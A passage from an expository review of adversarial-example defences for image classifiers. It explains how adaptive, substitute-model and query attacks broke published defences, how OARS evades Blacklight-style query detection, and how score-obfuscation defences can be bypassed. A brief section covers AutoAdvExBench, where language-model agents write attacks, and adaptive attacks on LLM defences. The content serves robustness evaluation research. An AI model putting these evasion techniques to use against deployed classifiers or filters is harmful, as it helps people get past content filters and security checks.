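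Randomised defences need more careful evaluation because they can classify the same image differently from run to run. One of the thirteen, a generative classifier, mislabelled 5–10% of clean MNIST images on any one run. If a model mislabels an unaltered image on 10% of runs, an evaluator who tests that image 20 times and keeps the worst result has an 88% chance of recording a successful attack. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best perturbation first and then measuring how often it works on fresh runs.

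### Thirteen published defences

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, and aimed for each to use a different idea. They did not drop any after seeing the results. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

The table covers seven of the defences. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255 or 0.031, except those for Ensemble Diversity.

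| Defence | What it does | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | 13.1% | 0% |
| The same, adversarially trained | | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Trains several networks to differ | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Gives each class a code word and trains several networks to predict its bits | 57% | under 5% |
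| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network with a replacement for the softmax loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
| The same, adversarially trained | | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup Inference | Blends the input with other images and averages the predictions | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains one detector per class and picks the highest score | 55% | 37% |

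"Circumvented" therefore covers a wide range of results. Some defences lost all their accuracy, while asymmetrical adversarial training kept 37%, and Tramèr and colleagues doubt that further attacks would lower that figure much. Mixup Inference kept 43.9%, only 1.4 percentage points more than the 42.5% that its underlying adversarially trained network kept without the defence. ME-Net kept 32%, less than the 40% or more that adversarial training alone achieves with the same architecture. As with thermometer encoding, training the combined system against a weak attack had produced a less robust network.

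Tramèr and colleagues describe nearly all of the thirteen evaluations as including adaptive attacks, and some design teams had tried several. However, Tramèr's team found none in the papers on the Max-Mahalanobis loss, on a defence that compresses images with a Fourier transform, or on EMPIR, an ensemble of networks with different numerical precision.

The successful attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than the ones that had failed. An attack with fewer parts is also easier to debug. The designers of one detector had tested it with an attack that summed four loss terms, two of which needed BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial example with ordinary PGD, then searched along the straight line back to the original image for a point that the detector would accept. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without any detections.

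### k-winners-take-all

Chang Xiao and others designed k-winners-take-all to mask gradients on purpose. It replaces a network's activation function, which transforms the outputs of each layer before the next layer receives them. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative outputs to zero. k-winners-take-all compares all the outputs y of a layer and keeps only the k largest:

φ(y)_j = y_j if y_j is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

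In the networks that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, k was a tenth of the layer's size.

If a layer's outputs are 3.00, 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50, and k is 2, the next layer receives 3.00, 2.00, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 2.01, the next layer receives 3.00, 0, 2.01 and 0. A change of 0.02 in one output has changed two of the next layer's inputs by about 2. The gradient does not capture this jump, because it describes how the loss changes while the same units' outputs remain the k largest.

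A real layer has thousands of units, so such switches happen constantly. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction, it stayed roughly level, jumped, and levelled off again as the input changed by at most 0.1%. They ran PGD for 400 steps, and the loss went up and down without a clear trend. The attack found some adversarial examples, but seemingly by chance.

The designers had run gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They had also tried transfer attacks from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attacks. But two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if they start from different random weights. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less. The designers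 had not tried any attack that queries the defended network directly.

The attack that worked smooths out the jumps by using many points around the current image. As printed, its formula is

g(x) = 2/(σM) · Σ [ ∇L(x + δ) + ∇L(x − δ) ]

L is the cross-entropy loss, M is 20,000 and each δ is random noise with a standard deviation σ of 8/255. The sum runs over M/2 draws of δ with two points each, so the attack computes 20,000 gradients per step, or two million per image over 100 steps. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

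The formula averages gradients, but the explanation that comes with it recommends estimating the slope from differences in the loss, as SPSA does. The two methods can disagree when a function has jumps. Suppose the loss falls by 1 per unit between jumps but jumps up by 0.003 after every 0.001, so that it rises by 2 per unit overall. Every gradient is −1, so their average is too, but the difference in loss between two points 0.02 apart gives a slope of about +2. The formula also divides by σ, which belongs in an estimate from differences and not in an average of gradients, so the formula may contain a misprint.

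Averaging gradients can still work against this defence, because different units stay active at different points and the slopes between jumps vary. Pintor and colleagues' repaired attack also averaged gradients, but used a tenth as many points.

### The Odds Are Odd

The Odds Are Odd, a detector by Kevin Roth, Yannic Kilcher and Thomas Hofmann, has usable gradients. Its original evaluation failed because the attacks optimised the wrong objective.

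The detector assumes that random noise disturbs an adversarial example more than a clean image. Let y be the label that the classifier gives an image x, and call z(x)_y − z(x)_i its lead over another label i, where z are the logits. The detector adds noise δ to the image many times and measures how much the lead shrinks on average:

Δ_i(x) = [ z(x)_y − z(x)_i ] − E over δ of [ z(x + δ)_y − z(x + δ)_i ]

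If Δ_i exceeds a threshold for any label i, the detector rejects the image. The lead can shrink a lot because noise overturns the label or because the lead was abnormally large. The invented figures in this table show how different attacks produce these two effects, assuming a threshold of 3.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinks by | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 7 | 1 | no |
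| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 | yes |
| PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 | yes |
| PGD with EOT | 30 | 25 | 5 | yes |
| Logits matched to a clean image | 8 | 7 | 1 | no |

The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary, where noise easily restores the correct label. PGD keeps raising the loss, so the wrong label ends with far too large a lead over the others. Because the detector is random, its designers also combined PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT). This makes the wrong label more stable under noise, but PGD still makes its lead as large as it can.

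Tramèr and colleagues gave PGD a different objective. They picked a clean image x_t from another class and looked for an altered image x′ within the bound whose logits matched:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

If an image has the same logits as an ordinary dog photograph, its lead for "dog" is also ordinary. The designers had reported detecting 71.4% of adversarial examples at a bound of 8/255. At that bound, this attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attack images. A version of the detector with ten sources of noise caught 10%. When the attack also averaged the matching objective over the noise, the detector caught none, although it rejects a small share of clean images.

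EOT helped only a little when the objective was wrong. Like the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, this one had learned to recognise particular attacks rather than adversarial examples in general. But Tramèr and colleagues note that matching logits is difficult on an adversarially trained network, and leave open how well the detector would work on one.

Asymmetrical adversarial training also held up at first because the attack used to test it had a badly chosen objective. In one version of the defence, each class has its own detector and the model picks the label with the highest score. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong labels. Suppose the true label scores 5 and two wrong ones score 3 and 1. Raising all three by 4 lifts the objective from 3 to 7, but the true label still leads with 9. Even an attack that fully maximised the objective could therefore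 fail to change the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong label at a time, raising its score relative to the others, and kept the best result for each image.

### Attacks without the weights

Mahmood and colleagues tested whether defences that fail under white-box attack still help against a weaker attacker. Their attacker trains a substitute model on labels that the defence returns, using Papernot and colleagues' procedure but starting with far more data. The strongest version starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or all 60,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The training set doubles after each of the first three rounds, so the CIFAR-10 substitute trains on 400,000 images in the fourth round.

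They ran six gradient attacks on the substitute, each in a targeted and an untargeted version, and passed the resulting images to the defence. The untargeted momentum attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy the most, to 25.9% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives each defence's accuracy gain or loss relative to the undefended network under that attack, and its change in clean accuracy, both in percentage points. For a defence with several strength settings, the table shows the one with the largest gain.

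| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-10, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attack | Fashion-MNIST, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer Zones | Rejects an image unless all its networks agree | +66.7 | −17.1 | +80.9 | −15.8 |
| The Odds Are Odd | Rejects images that noise disturbs too much | +31.9 | −21.4 | +2.4 | −18.1 |
| Barrage of Random Transforms | Applies several random transformations in random order | +18.4 | −17.7 | +30.6 | −15.4 |
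| Feature Distillation | Compresses the image with a modified JPEG method | +13.8 | −21.5 | −4.3 | −8.2 |
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the image with neural networks | +8.4 | −4.3 | +7.4 | −0.5 |
| Distribution Classifier | Labels an image from its predictions at many random sizes | −1.0 | −9.6 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Error-correcting codes | Predicts the bits of a code word | −3.0 | −3.7 | +7.4 | −1.4 |
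| Ensemble Diversity | Trains several networks to differ | −11.2 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| k-winners-take-all | Keeps the largest outputs in each layer | −12.4 | −5.3 | −4.8 | −0.5 |

On each data set, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points under every attack. Only Buffer Zones exceeded that on both data sets. Every defence that exceeded it on either lost at least 15 points of clean accuracy at the strength that gave its best result. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that such protection still requires giving up some clean accuracy.

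The 25-point threshold is uninformative for the targeted attacks. They all left the undefended CIFAR-10 network with at least 77.7% accuracy, so no defence could have gained more than 22.3 points. Large gains were possible against the untargeted momentum attack, but most of the defences still gained little or lost accuracy.

### Buffer Zones

Buffer Zones runs an image through several networks, eight in the version above. Each applies its own fixed, secret transformation to the image before classifying it. If the networks don't all agree on a label, the defence rejects the image as adversarial. An attacker must therefore make every network give the same wrong label.

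The attacker also loses training data when the defence rejects images. The substitute has no label for "rejected", so Mahmood and colleagues had their attacker discard every image the defence rejected. They argue that using those images would complicate the attack, and leave open whether it would help. It might, because the attacker can infer from a rejection that the networks disagree about that image.

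Their own figures suggest that this attack was not well adapted to Buffer Zones. They also ran a simpler version, which trains the substitute on the original labels and never queries the defence. On CIFAR-10, the defence kept 89.2% accuracy against the simpler attack and 92.6% against the one that used its answers. The attack with query access should be at least as strong, because the attacker can always ignore the answers, but it was slightly weaker. Fashion-MNIST shows the same pattern, with 90.3% and 92.0%.

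Both CIFAR-10 figures are higher than the defence's clean accuracy of 75.7%. For an ordinary classifier this would indicate a faulty evaluation, as it did for Sabre, but this defence can also reject images. Rejecting an adversarial image counts as a success, while rejecting a clean one apparently counts as an error, so a defence that rejected everything would score 100% under attack and 0% on clean images. The gain of 66.7 points therefore includes many images that the defence rejected rather than classified.

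Three of the four people who ran the comparison had also designed Buffer Zones, and they took their attack settings from the paper that introduced it. Buffer Zones had been built to resist this attack, while the other eight defences were mostly being tested against it for the first time. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but Buffer Zones, which did best, is the defence that most needs to be attacked by someone else, ideally someone who knows the transformations or tries to infer them through queries.

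### What more access is worth

The next table compares the four shared defences on CIFAR-10. The full-access results come from Tramèr and colleagues, and the others come from the untargeted momentum attack of Mahmood and colleagues. The two groups used different networks and settings, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

| Network | Full access | No queries, all training data | Queries, 1% of data | Queries, 25% of data | Queries, all data |
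|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | not tested | 38.4% | 79.3% | 59.7% | 25.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 0% | 38.5% | 77.5% | 33.9% | 13.5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 0% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 41.2% | 14.7% |
| Error-correcting codes | under 5% | 38.1% | 93.3% | 41.4% | 22.9% |
| The Odds Are Odd | 0% | 61.7% | 89.7% | 75.8% | 57.8% |
| Buffer Zones | not tested | 89.2% | 99.3% | 97.1% | 92.6% |

The first four networks perform almost identically against an attacker who cannot query them. An attacker who can query them but has only 1% of the data, or 500 images, does little harm to any of them. With a quarter of the data, the attack already harms k-winners-take-all and Ensemble Diversity far more than the undefended network.

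Mahmood and colleagues attribute the weak result for k-winners-take-all to its slightly lower clean accuracy, which they say came from using a different software library. But the difference in clean accuracy is 5 points, while the gap under attack reaches 26. They offer no explanation for the weak result of Ensemble Diversity, whose clean accuracy was higher than the undefended network's.

The Odds Are Odd is the only one of the four defences whose usefulness depends heavily on the attacker's access. It is useless against an attacker who has the weights, but it kept 57.8% accuracy against the strongest substitute attack. It might be worthwhile for someone who can keep the weights secret and accept a loss of 21 percentage points of accuracy on clean images, if the benefit holds on their data, though it almost disappeared on Fashion-MNIST.

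Mahmood and colleagues do not claim to have broken any of the defences, and they left out attacks that rely on queries alone because a little randomness can defeat them. That is a fair reason for the four defences that randomise their input, but the other five, including k-winners-take-all and Buffer Zones, are deterministic. Square Attack, which needs only the model's scores, had already lowered the accuracy of k-winners-take-all more than any of AutoAttack's gradient attacks did. The substitute results may therefore considerably overstate how accurate the deterministic defences are against an attacker who relies on queries.

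### Does white-box robustness carry over?

Mahmood and colleagues justify their study by arguing that white-box robustness does not guarantee black-box robustness. This is true only of measured robustness, because an attacker who has the model's weights can also run every black-box attack.

The error-correcting defence, for example, kept 57% accuracy under its designers' white-box attacks, 22.9% under the black-box substitute attack, and less than 5% under the white-box attack by Tramèr and colleagues. The 57% was too high because the defence's code applied a logarithm after each network's last step and another when computing the loss, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Once the attackers removed the unnecessary operations, the white-box attack was again more effective than the black-box one.

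Robustness to black-box attackers, by contrast, need not carry over to white-box ones, as the results for The Odds Are Odd illustrate.

### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They argue, in what they call an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem", that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They also note that AutoAttack covered four of the thirteen defences they studied, only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely, and can't be applied directly to defences that reject images.

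This is a convincing argument against relying on any fixed set of attacks. It doesn't rule out a program that reads a description of the defence, examines the code and writes a new attack, as the researchers did. No such program was available in 2020, but language models have since made the idea testable.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this task from a group that again includes Tramèr. A language-model agent receives a paper describing a defence and code that implements it, and must produce adversarial images that get past the defence. Scoring is simple because a program can run the defence on the images and count the errors.

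They searched 612,495 papers for defences and kept 211 that proposed sufficiently different ones and came with code. They got only 46 of these to run, mostly because of outdated software or missing instructions. Some papers had several implementations, so the 46 papers provided 51 implementations. They added 24 more from an online course on evaluating robustness, whose teachers had rewritten published defences to be as clear as possible.

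| Agent | Real research code (51) | Teaching exercises (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the exercises | 13% | 75% |
| Best on real code | 21% | 54% |

The agent that did best on the exercises, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 75% on them but only 13% on real code. Both sets contain defences from the research literature, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in understanding and running untidy code, though the exercises may also include easier defences.

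Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have seen published attacks on some of these defences during training. They consider this a minor problem for now because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not improve its success rate much. An agent can also break some defences with gradient-free attacks, without working out what is wrong with the gradient. They warn that breaking the benchmark's version of a defence doesn't prove the defence itself is broken, since that version may use poor settings.

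These results contradict the strict form of the 2020 claim, because programs attacked 21% of the real implementations on their own. Human experts were still well ahead in March 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 21% figure doesn't show what current agents can do.

More recent related work studies attacks on language models. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others reported that adaptive attacks had overcome 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates close to zero. In March 2026, Alexander Panfilov and others reported that a coding agent had developed attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones.

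## Defences built against query attacks

The operator of an online classifier can keep its weights secret, so an attacker without a good substitute model has to send it images and learn from its outputs. Some defences are designed only to disrupt this process and are not claimed to withstand an attacker who has the weights. Stateful detection records past queries and rejects new ones that are too similar. Other defences answer every query but add noise or alter the scores to mislead attacks that rely on the outputs.

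### Fingerprints of past queries

A query attack sends hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users rarely do. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of clean images. Comparing whole pictures would be too slow, since checking one query against a million earlier ones took 23 minutes on their server. Their detector, Blacklight, therefore reduces each query to a short fingerprint:

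1. Round the pixel values to coarse levels, so that the smallest changes disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row and cut it into overlapping windows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so windows of 20 values that start one value apart give 3,053 windows.
3. Combine each window with a secret random value and pass it through a one-way hash function. This produces a number that an attacker can neither predict nor reverse, and that changes completely if any value in the window changes.
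4. Sort the numbers and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of entries, such as 25, with any stored fingerprint.

Changing one rounded value affects only the 20 windows that contain it. On average, that replaces about 0.33 of the fingerprint's 50 entries (50 × 20/3,053), so near-copies of an image have nearly identical fingerprints. The attacker can't tell which windows supply the 50 entries, because that depends on the secret value.

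Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five query attacks on four image data sets. The attacks typically needed thousands of queries to succeed, but Blacklight detected most of them after two to six. The Boundary Attack took longer to detect, though still fewer than 40 queries on average. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded. Rejecting queries works better than banning accounts, because an attacker can get around a ban by opening new accounts, and an honest user flagged by mistake loses only one answer. In the same tests, an earlier detector by Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner flagged less than 2% of an attack's queries, and attackers who continued under new accounts succeeded 78–100% of the time.

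Lowering the number of shared entries that triggers a rejection lets the detector catch attack queries that differ more from each other, but it also causes more false alarms. Li and colleagues suggest setting this threshold by measuring how much the training images differ. They also derive a formula in which the probability of a match falls very quickly as two images become less alike. Both methods suit a service that receives unrelated photographs, but they could badly underestimate false alarms if users send successive frames of a video or submit the same picture twice, because those queries resemble each other as closely as an attacker's do.

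### Using rejections as a guide

An attacker can infer from each rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used this in a strategy called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The attacker sends a batch of noisy copies of an image and counts the rejections. If there are too many, they add more noise to the next batch, and otherwise they add less. By repeatedly halving the range, they find the smallest amount of noise that usually gets through. The attacker then runs an ordinary query attack with changes of that size, and replaces any query that the service still rejects with a new random one.

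Adding more noise can get a query past a fingerprint detector. Suppose the detector rounds pixel values to steps of 50 intensity levels, and the attacker moves every value up or down by one level. About 2% of the values then round differently. A window of 20 values has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of staying the same, so about 33 of the fingerprint's 50 entries match, and a detector with a threshold of 25 rejects the query. If the attacker moves every value by five levels, about 10% round differently and only 12% of windows stay the same. Only about six entries then match, so the detector accepts the query. A change of five levels is within the usual perturbation bound of eight.

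Feng and colleagues added OARS to six existing attacks and tested them on four stateful detectors, including Blacklight and the earlier system by Chen, Carlini and Wagner. They first confirmed that Blacklight stopped the original attacks, even when the attacker disguised queries by rotating or shifting the image. With OARS, the best attacks succeeded almost every time against each detector, on several data sets. Searching for the right amount of noise takes extra queries, and the attacker also needs extra accounts if the detector bans them, but Feng and colleagues judged the totals practical. Attack success also stayed high against several modified detectors that they built to resist OARS.

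Blacklight's original evaluation had already included a hypothetical attacker who learns the exact gradient from every query. Blacklight detected every such attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's method, but only 81% of those modelled on PGD. The rest may have escaped because PGD can take large steps, which is also how OARS avoids detection.

### Adding noise to the image

The simplest way to make a model's answers misleading to an attacker is to add fresh random noise to every incoming image, which hides small differences between scores. But the noise also affects honest users. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) report in *Closing the Gap* that noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 13% but lowered clean accuracy by almost 30%. They measured robust accuracy against PopSkipJump, a version of the label-only attack HopSkipJump adapted to randomised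 classifiers.

One proposed defence adds noise only when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. A label-only attack has to explore the boundary between two labels, where the two leading probabilities are equal and so neither can exceed 50%. The classifier is much more confident about most ordinary photographs. In the paper's tests, the defence raised robust accuracy against PopSkipJump by up to 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2%.

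### Bending the score curve

Score-based attacks try to lower the margin, which is the true label's lead over its strongest rival. A service can defend against them by reporting a false margin while still returning the correct label. In 2022, Sizhe Chen and others introduced a defence of this type, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which has two versions. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, February 2026) gives formulas for both versions and for the alternative it proposes.

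All three divide the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ. Let m be the true margin and b the lower end of its interval. The service reports:

- AAA-linear: 2b + τ − m, which reverses the slope inside each interval.
- AAA-sine: m + 0.7τ · sin(2πm/τ), which adds a wave.
- Dashed Line Defense: either b + hτ + (1 − h)(m − b) or b + hτ − h(m − b). These are a rising and a falling line, and the defence switches between them as m changes.

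The table gives the reported margins for τ = 6 and h = 0.3, with the Dashed Line Defense switching lines every 0.12, as in the experiments by Fu and colleagues.

| True margin | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 5.23 |
| 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.34 | 3.83 |
| 1.7 | 4.3 | 5.81 | 2.99 |
| 1.6 | 4.4 | 5.78 | 1.32 |
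| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.60 | 2.15 |

Suppose an attacker has an image with a true margin of 5.0 and finds a change that lowers the margin to 4.3. Under AAA-linear, the reported margin rises from 1.0 to 1.7, so an ordinary attack discards the change. An attacker who knows about the defence instead keeps changes that raise the reported margin. The AAA paper had already acknowledged this weakness and offered the sine version as the remedy.

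Under AAA-sine, the same change lowers the reported margin from 1.36 to 0.19, and the attack accepts it. Any moderate reduction in the true margin then raises the reported margin, so the attack gets stuck at a true margin of about 4.3.

In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) escape this low point in the reported margin with PendulumAttack, which switches between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever k attempts in a row have failed. In the example, the attacker starts keeping changes that raise the reported margin, which can take the true margin from 4.3 through 2.9 to 1.7, where the reported margin peaks. The attacker then reverses again and follows the reported margin down towards zero. The reported margin also rises on the other side of 4.3, so a reversal may take the image back to where it came from, and the attack may need several reversals.

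Against the AAA-sine defence on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 0.05 (12.75 intensity levels), Square Attack, the random-search method in AutoAttack, succeeded on 45.8% of images. Adding PendulumAttack with k = 10 raised this to 81.4%, but it also raised the average number of queries per success from 115 to 2,946.

Fu and colleagues had published nearly the same tactic five months earlier and found that it also lowered AAA-sine's accuracy on ImageNet. Both groups were promoting a rival defence, but they reached the same result separately and on different data sets.

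### Does the dashed line hold?

The dashed line is meant to mislead an attacker in both directions. Suppose the attacker's current image has a true margin of 4.9, which the service reports as 5.23. A small change that lowers the true margin to 4.3 lowers the reported margin to 0.51, so the attacker accepts it. The attack is then stuck, because every later image in the table has a higher reported margin, even the one with a true margin of 0.5, which is close to changing the label. Reversing direction may only lead back to the image at 4.9, which has the highest reported margin in the column.

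Fu and colleagues tested four versions of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that the network labelled correctly, with up to 2,500 queries per image and a bound of 0.05. The first was the original, and the second reversed direction when stuck. The other two sometimes accepted a change that seemed to weaken the attack, one with a fixed probability and the other with a probability that shrank over time (simulated annealing). The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-50, in per cent. The noise has a level of 0.02.

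| Attack | No defence | Input noise | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Original Square Attack | 1.6 | 53.3 | 52.4 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| Reverses when stuck | 5.9 | 55.7 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 71.9 |
| Accepts some worse images | 36.4 | 53.1 | 55.8 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 60.9 |

The reversing attack severely damages both versions of AAA but hardly affects the Dashed Line Defense. Simulated annealing lowers the new defence's accuracy the most, to 60.9%, which is still the best worst-case figure in the table. But simulated annealing is a poor test of a defence, because it leaves even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, while the original attack reduces that network to 1.6%. The 60.9% is therefore a loose upper limit on the defence's worst-case accuracy, and tuning the attack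 might lower it considerably.

Fu and colleagues also prove a bound for a randomised version of the defence. If each change to the image moves the margin by less than a small amount e, and the margin starts at τ or more, an ordinary attack succeeds with a probability of at most pⁿ, where p is the chance that the service uses the rising line and n is (τ − e)/e, rounded down. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and e = 0.5, the bound is 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%, even with unlimited queries. Yet the original Square Attack succeeded against this version on about 30% of images, so the bound's assumptions can't have held for most of those. Square Attack makes large changes, which can carry an image past a whole interval at once, and some images probably start with a margin below 6.

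### Scaling the scores at random

Random Logit Scaling (RLS), the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues published in July 2026, multiplies all the logits by a fresh random number m for each query. Since m is positive, the order of the logits and the predicted label stay the same, but the probabilities change a great deal. If the top label is four times as probable as the next before scaling, it becomes twice as probable at m = 0.5 and 64 times as probable at m = 3. An attacker who compares two images can't tell whether their scores differ because of the images or because of m.

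On CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on every image against an undefended ResNet-18. Its success rate fell to 59.9% when m ranged from 0.5 to 10 and to 43.1% when m ranged from 0.5 to 1,000. On ImageNet, the same two ranges reduced it from 100% to 59.6% and 48.5%. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the scores became less useful to honest users because the expected calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%. AAA-sine lowered this error to 2.2%.

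Averaging the scores over repeated queries of the same image, as EOT does, removes much of the protection. For the wider range of m, Square Attack's success rate was 42.5% with ten queries per step, 75.7% with 25, and 73.2% with 100. With 100 queries per step, the limit of 10,000 queries allows only 100 steps, so the attack may have run out of queries before finding all the adversarial examples it could.

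Dashtbani and colleagues also found that doubling the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised the attack's success rate without averaging by only about two percentage points. They took this as evidence that RLS is robust and doesn't just delay the attack. But the success rate levelled off for an attack that ignored the defence, and averaging raised it well above that plateau.

An attacker can probably cancel m without averaging. Multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, so an attacker could compute this ratio, free of randomness, from a single query. Their adaptive attack on RLS used averaging instead. Until someone tests an attack that uses the ratio, the reported success rates are weak evidence of how well RLS resists an attacker who knows how it works.

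### Misdirecting the gradient

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a defence that involves no randomness. It uses the model's weights to work out how each logit responds to each pixel, and thus the direction in which the true margin falls. It then looks for a nearby set of probabilities whose implied gradient points away from that direction. The top label must stay the same, and the changes to the probabilities may total at most 0.5. The calculation is approximate because it assumes that the altered logits respond to the pixels just as the real ones do. The defence adds about 15% to the time taken to classify an image.

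With a limit of 1,000 queries and an l-infinity bound of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on 99.4% of CIFAR-10 images without a defence, 30.7% with Gradient Confusion, 43.4% with AAA and 47.3% with RLS. On an ImageNet vision transformer, Gradient Confusion reduced success from 97.9% to 33.8%, while AAA reduced it to 26.7%. Gradient Confusion also changed the scores more than the other defences did. On ImageNet its changes added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for RLS and 0.28 for AAA. The 0.58 is above the intended limit of 0.5, perhaps because the defence rescales the probabilities after choosing them.

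The successful attacks on CIFAR-10 needed only 11 queries on average. The model misclassified those images after almost random changes, before the scores could do much to guide or mislead the attack, so no defence that leaves the labels unchanged can protect such images.

Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the direction implied by the altered scores and the true one. It averaged 25 to 28 degrees over 100 steps on ten CIFAR-10 images. A step that is off by 27 degrees still makes 89% of the intended progress, so the angle alone doesn't explain why most attacks failed. It also doesn't show how many would succeed with more than 1,000 queries.

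They also ran averaging and PendulumAttack against three defences on the vision transformer. The table gives the share of successful attacks.

| Defence | Averaging over ten queries | PendulumAttack |
|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| RLS | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

Taking the stronger attack on each defence, Javeri and colleagues conclude that theirs, Gradient Confusion, is the most robust. But neither adaptive attack targets the way Gradient Confusion works. Averaging can't help against it or AAA-sine, because both give the same answer every time, so nine queries in ten are wasted. PendulumAttack was built for AAA's wave. Plain Square Attack also did better against Gradient Confusion, at 33.8%, than either adaptive version, although the paper doesn't say which norm the adaptive tests used. Because the adaptive versions did worse than the original,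 their results are not evidence that Gradient Confusion is robust to adaptive attackers.

The robustness figures for RLS, the Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion all come from the people who designed these defences. The Gradient Confusion paper reports a second set of results for RLS, but these aren't independent, because AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh co-wrote both that paper and the RLS paper.

### Attacks that ignore the scores

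AAA, RLS, the Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion never change the top label, so a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump works as well against them as against an undefended model. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Fu and colleagues write that their defence neither helps nor harms against such attacks. Input noise can change labels, so it also hinders label-only attacks. Stateful detection works too, because label-only attacks send near-copies of the same image, and Blacklight usually detected HopSkipJump within a few queries.

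Transfer attacks evade both kinds of defence. They send the target model only the finished image, so they don't use the model's scores and the detector has no earlier query to match. Li and colleagues recommend combining Blacklight with ensemble adversarial training to defend against transfer attacks, but later transfer attacks largely overcame that training.

### What extra queries are worth

Dashtbani and colleagues reply that label-only attacks need thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks may need only dozens. If a defence makes the scores useless, the attacker has to use a slower method, and a longer attack is easier to detect. PendulumAttack's results against AAA-sine give an idea of the difference. At an assumed price of one dollar per thousand queries, an adversarial image would cost about 11 cents with plain Square Attack and three dollars with PendulumAttack. The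 higher price would hardly deter someone who needs a single image to get past a content filter, but it could matter to someone who needs a new one for every upload.

Athalye and colleagues, by contrast, consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computation artificially. In their view, a defence that only makes an attack take longer is no more robust. This is convincing when the attacker has the weights, because the attack then runs on the attacker's own hardware, where the defender cannot observe or stop it. Queries, however, pass through the provider, who can count them, charge for them and refuse them. A limit on queries can therefore be a legitimate part of a threat model, as long as the provider enforces it and evaluators measure robust accuracy at that limit with attacks adapted to the defence.

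A limit on queries is hard to enforce. An attacker can get around a per-account limit by using many accounts. Blacklight therefore compares queries across all accounts, but OARS shows that attackers can avoid that comparison too. Attackers can also reuse an adversarial image without repeating the queries that produced it. If the model doesn't change, the same image will keep fooling it, and the attacker can share it with others who never send an exploratory query.

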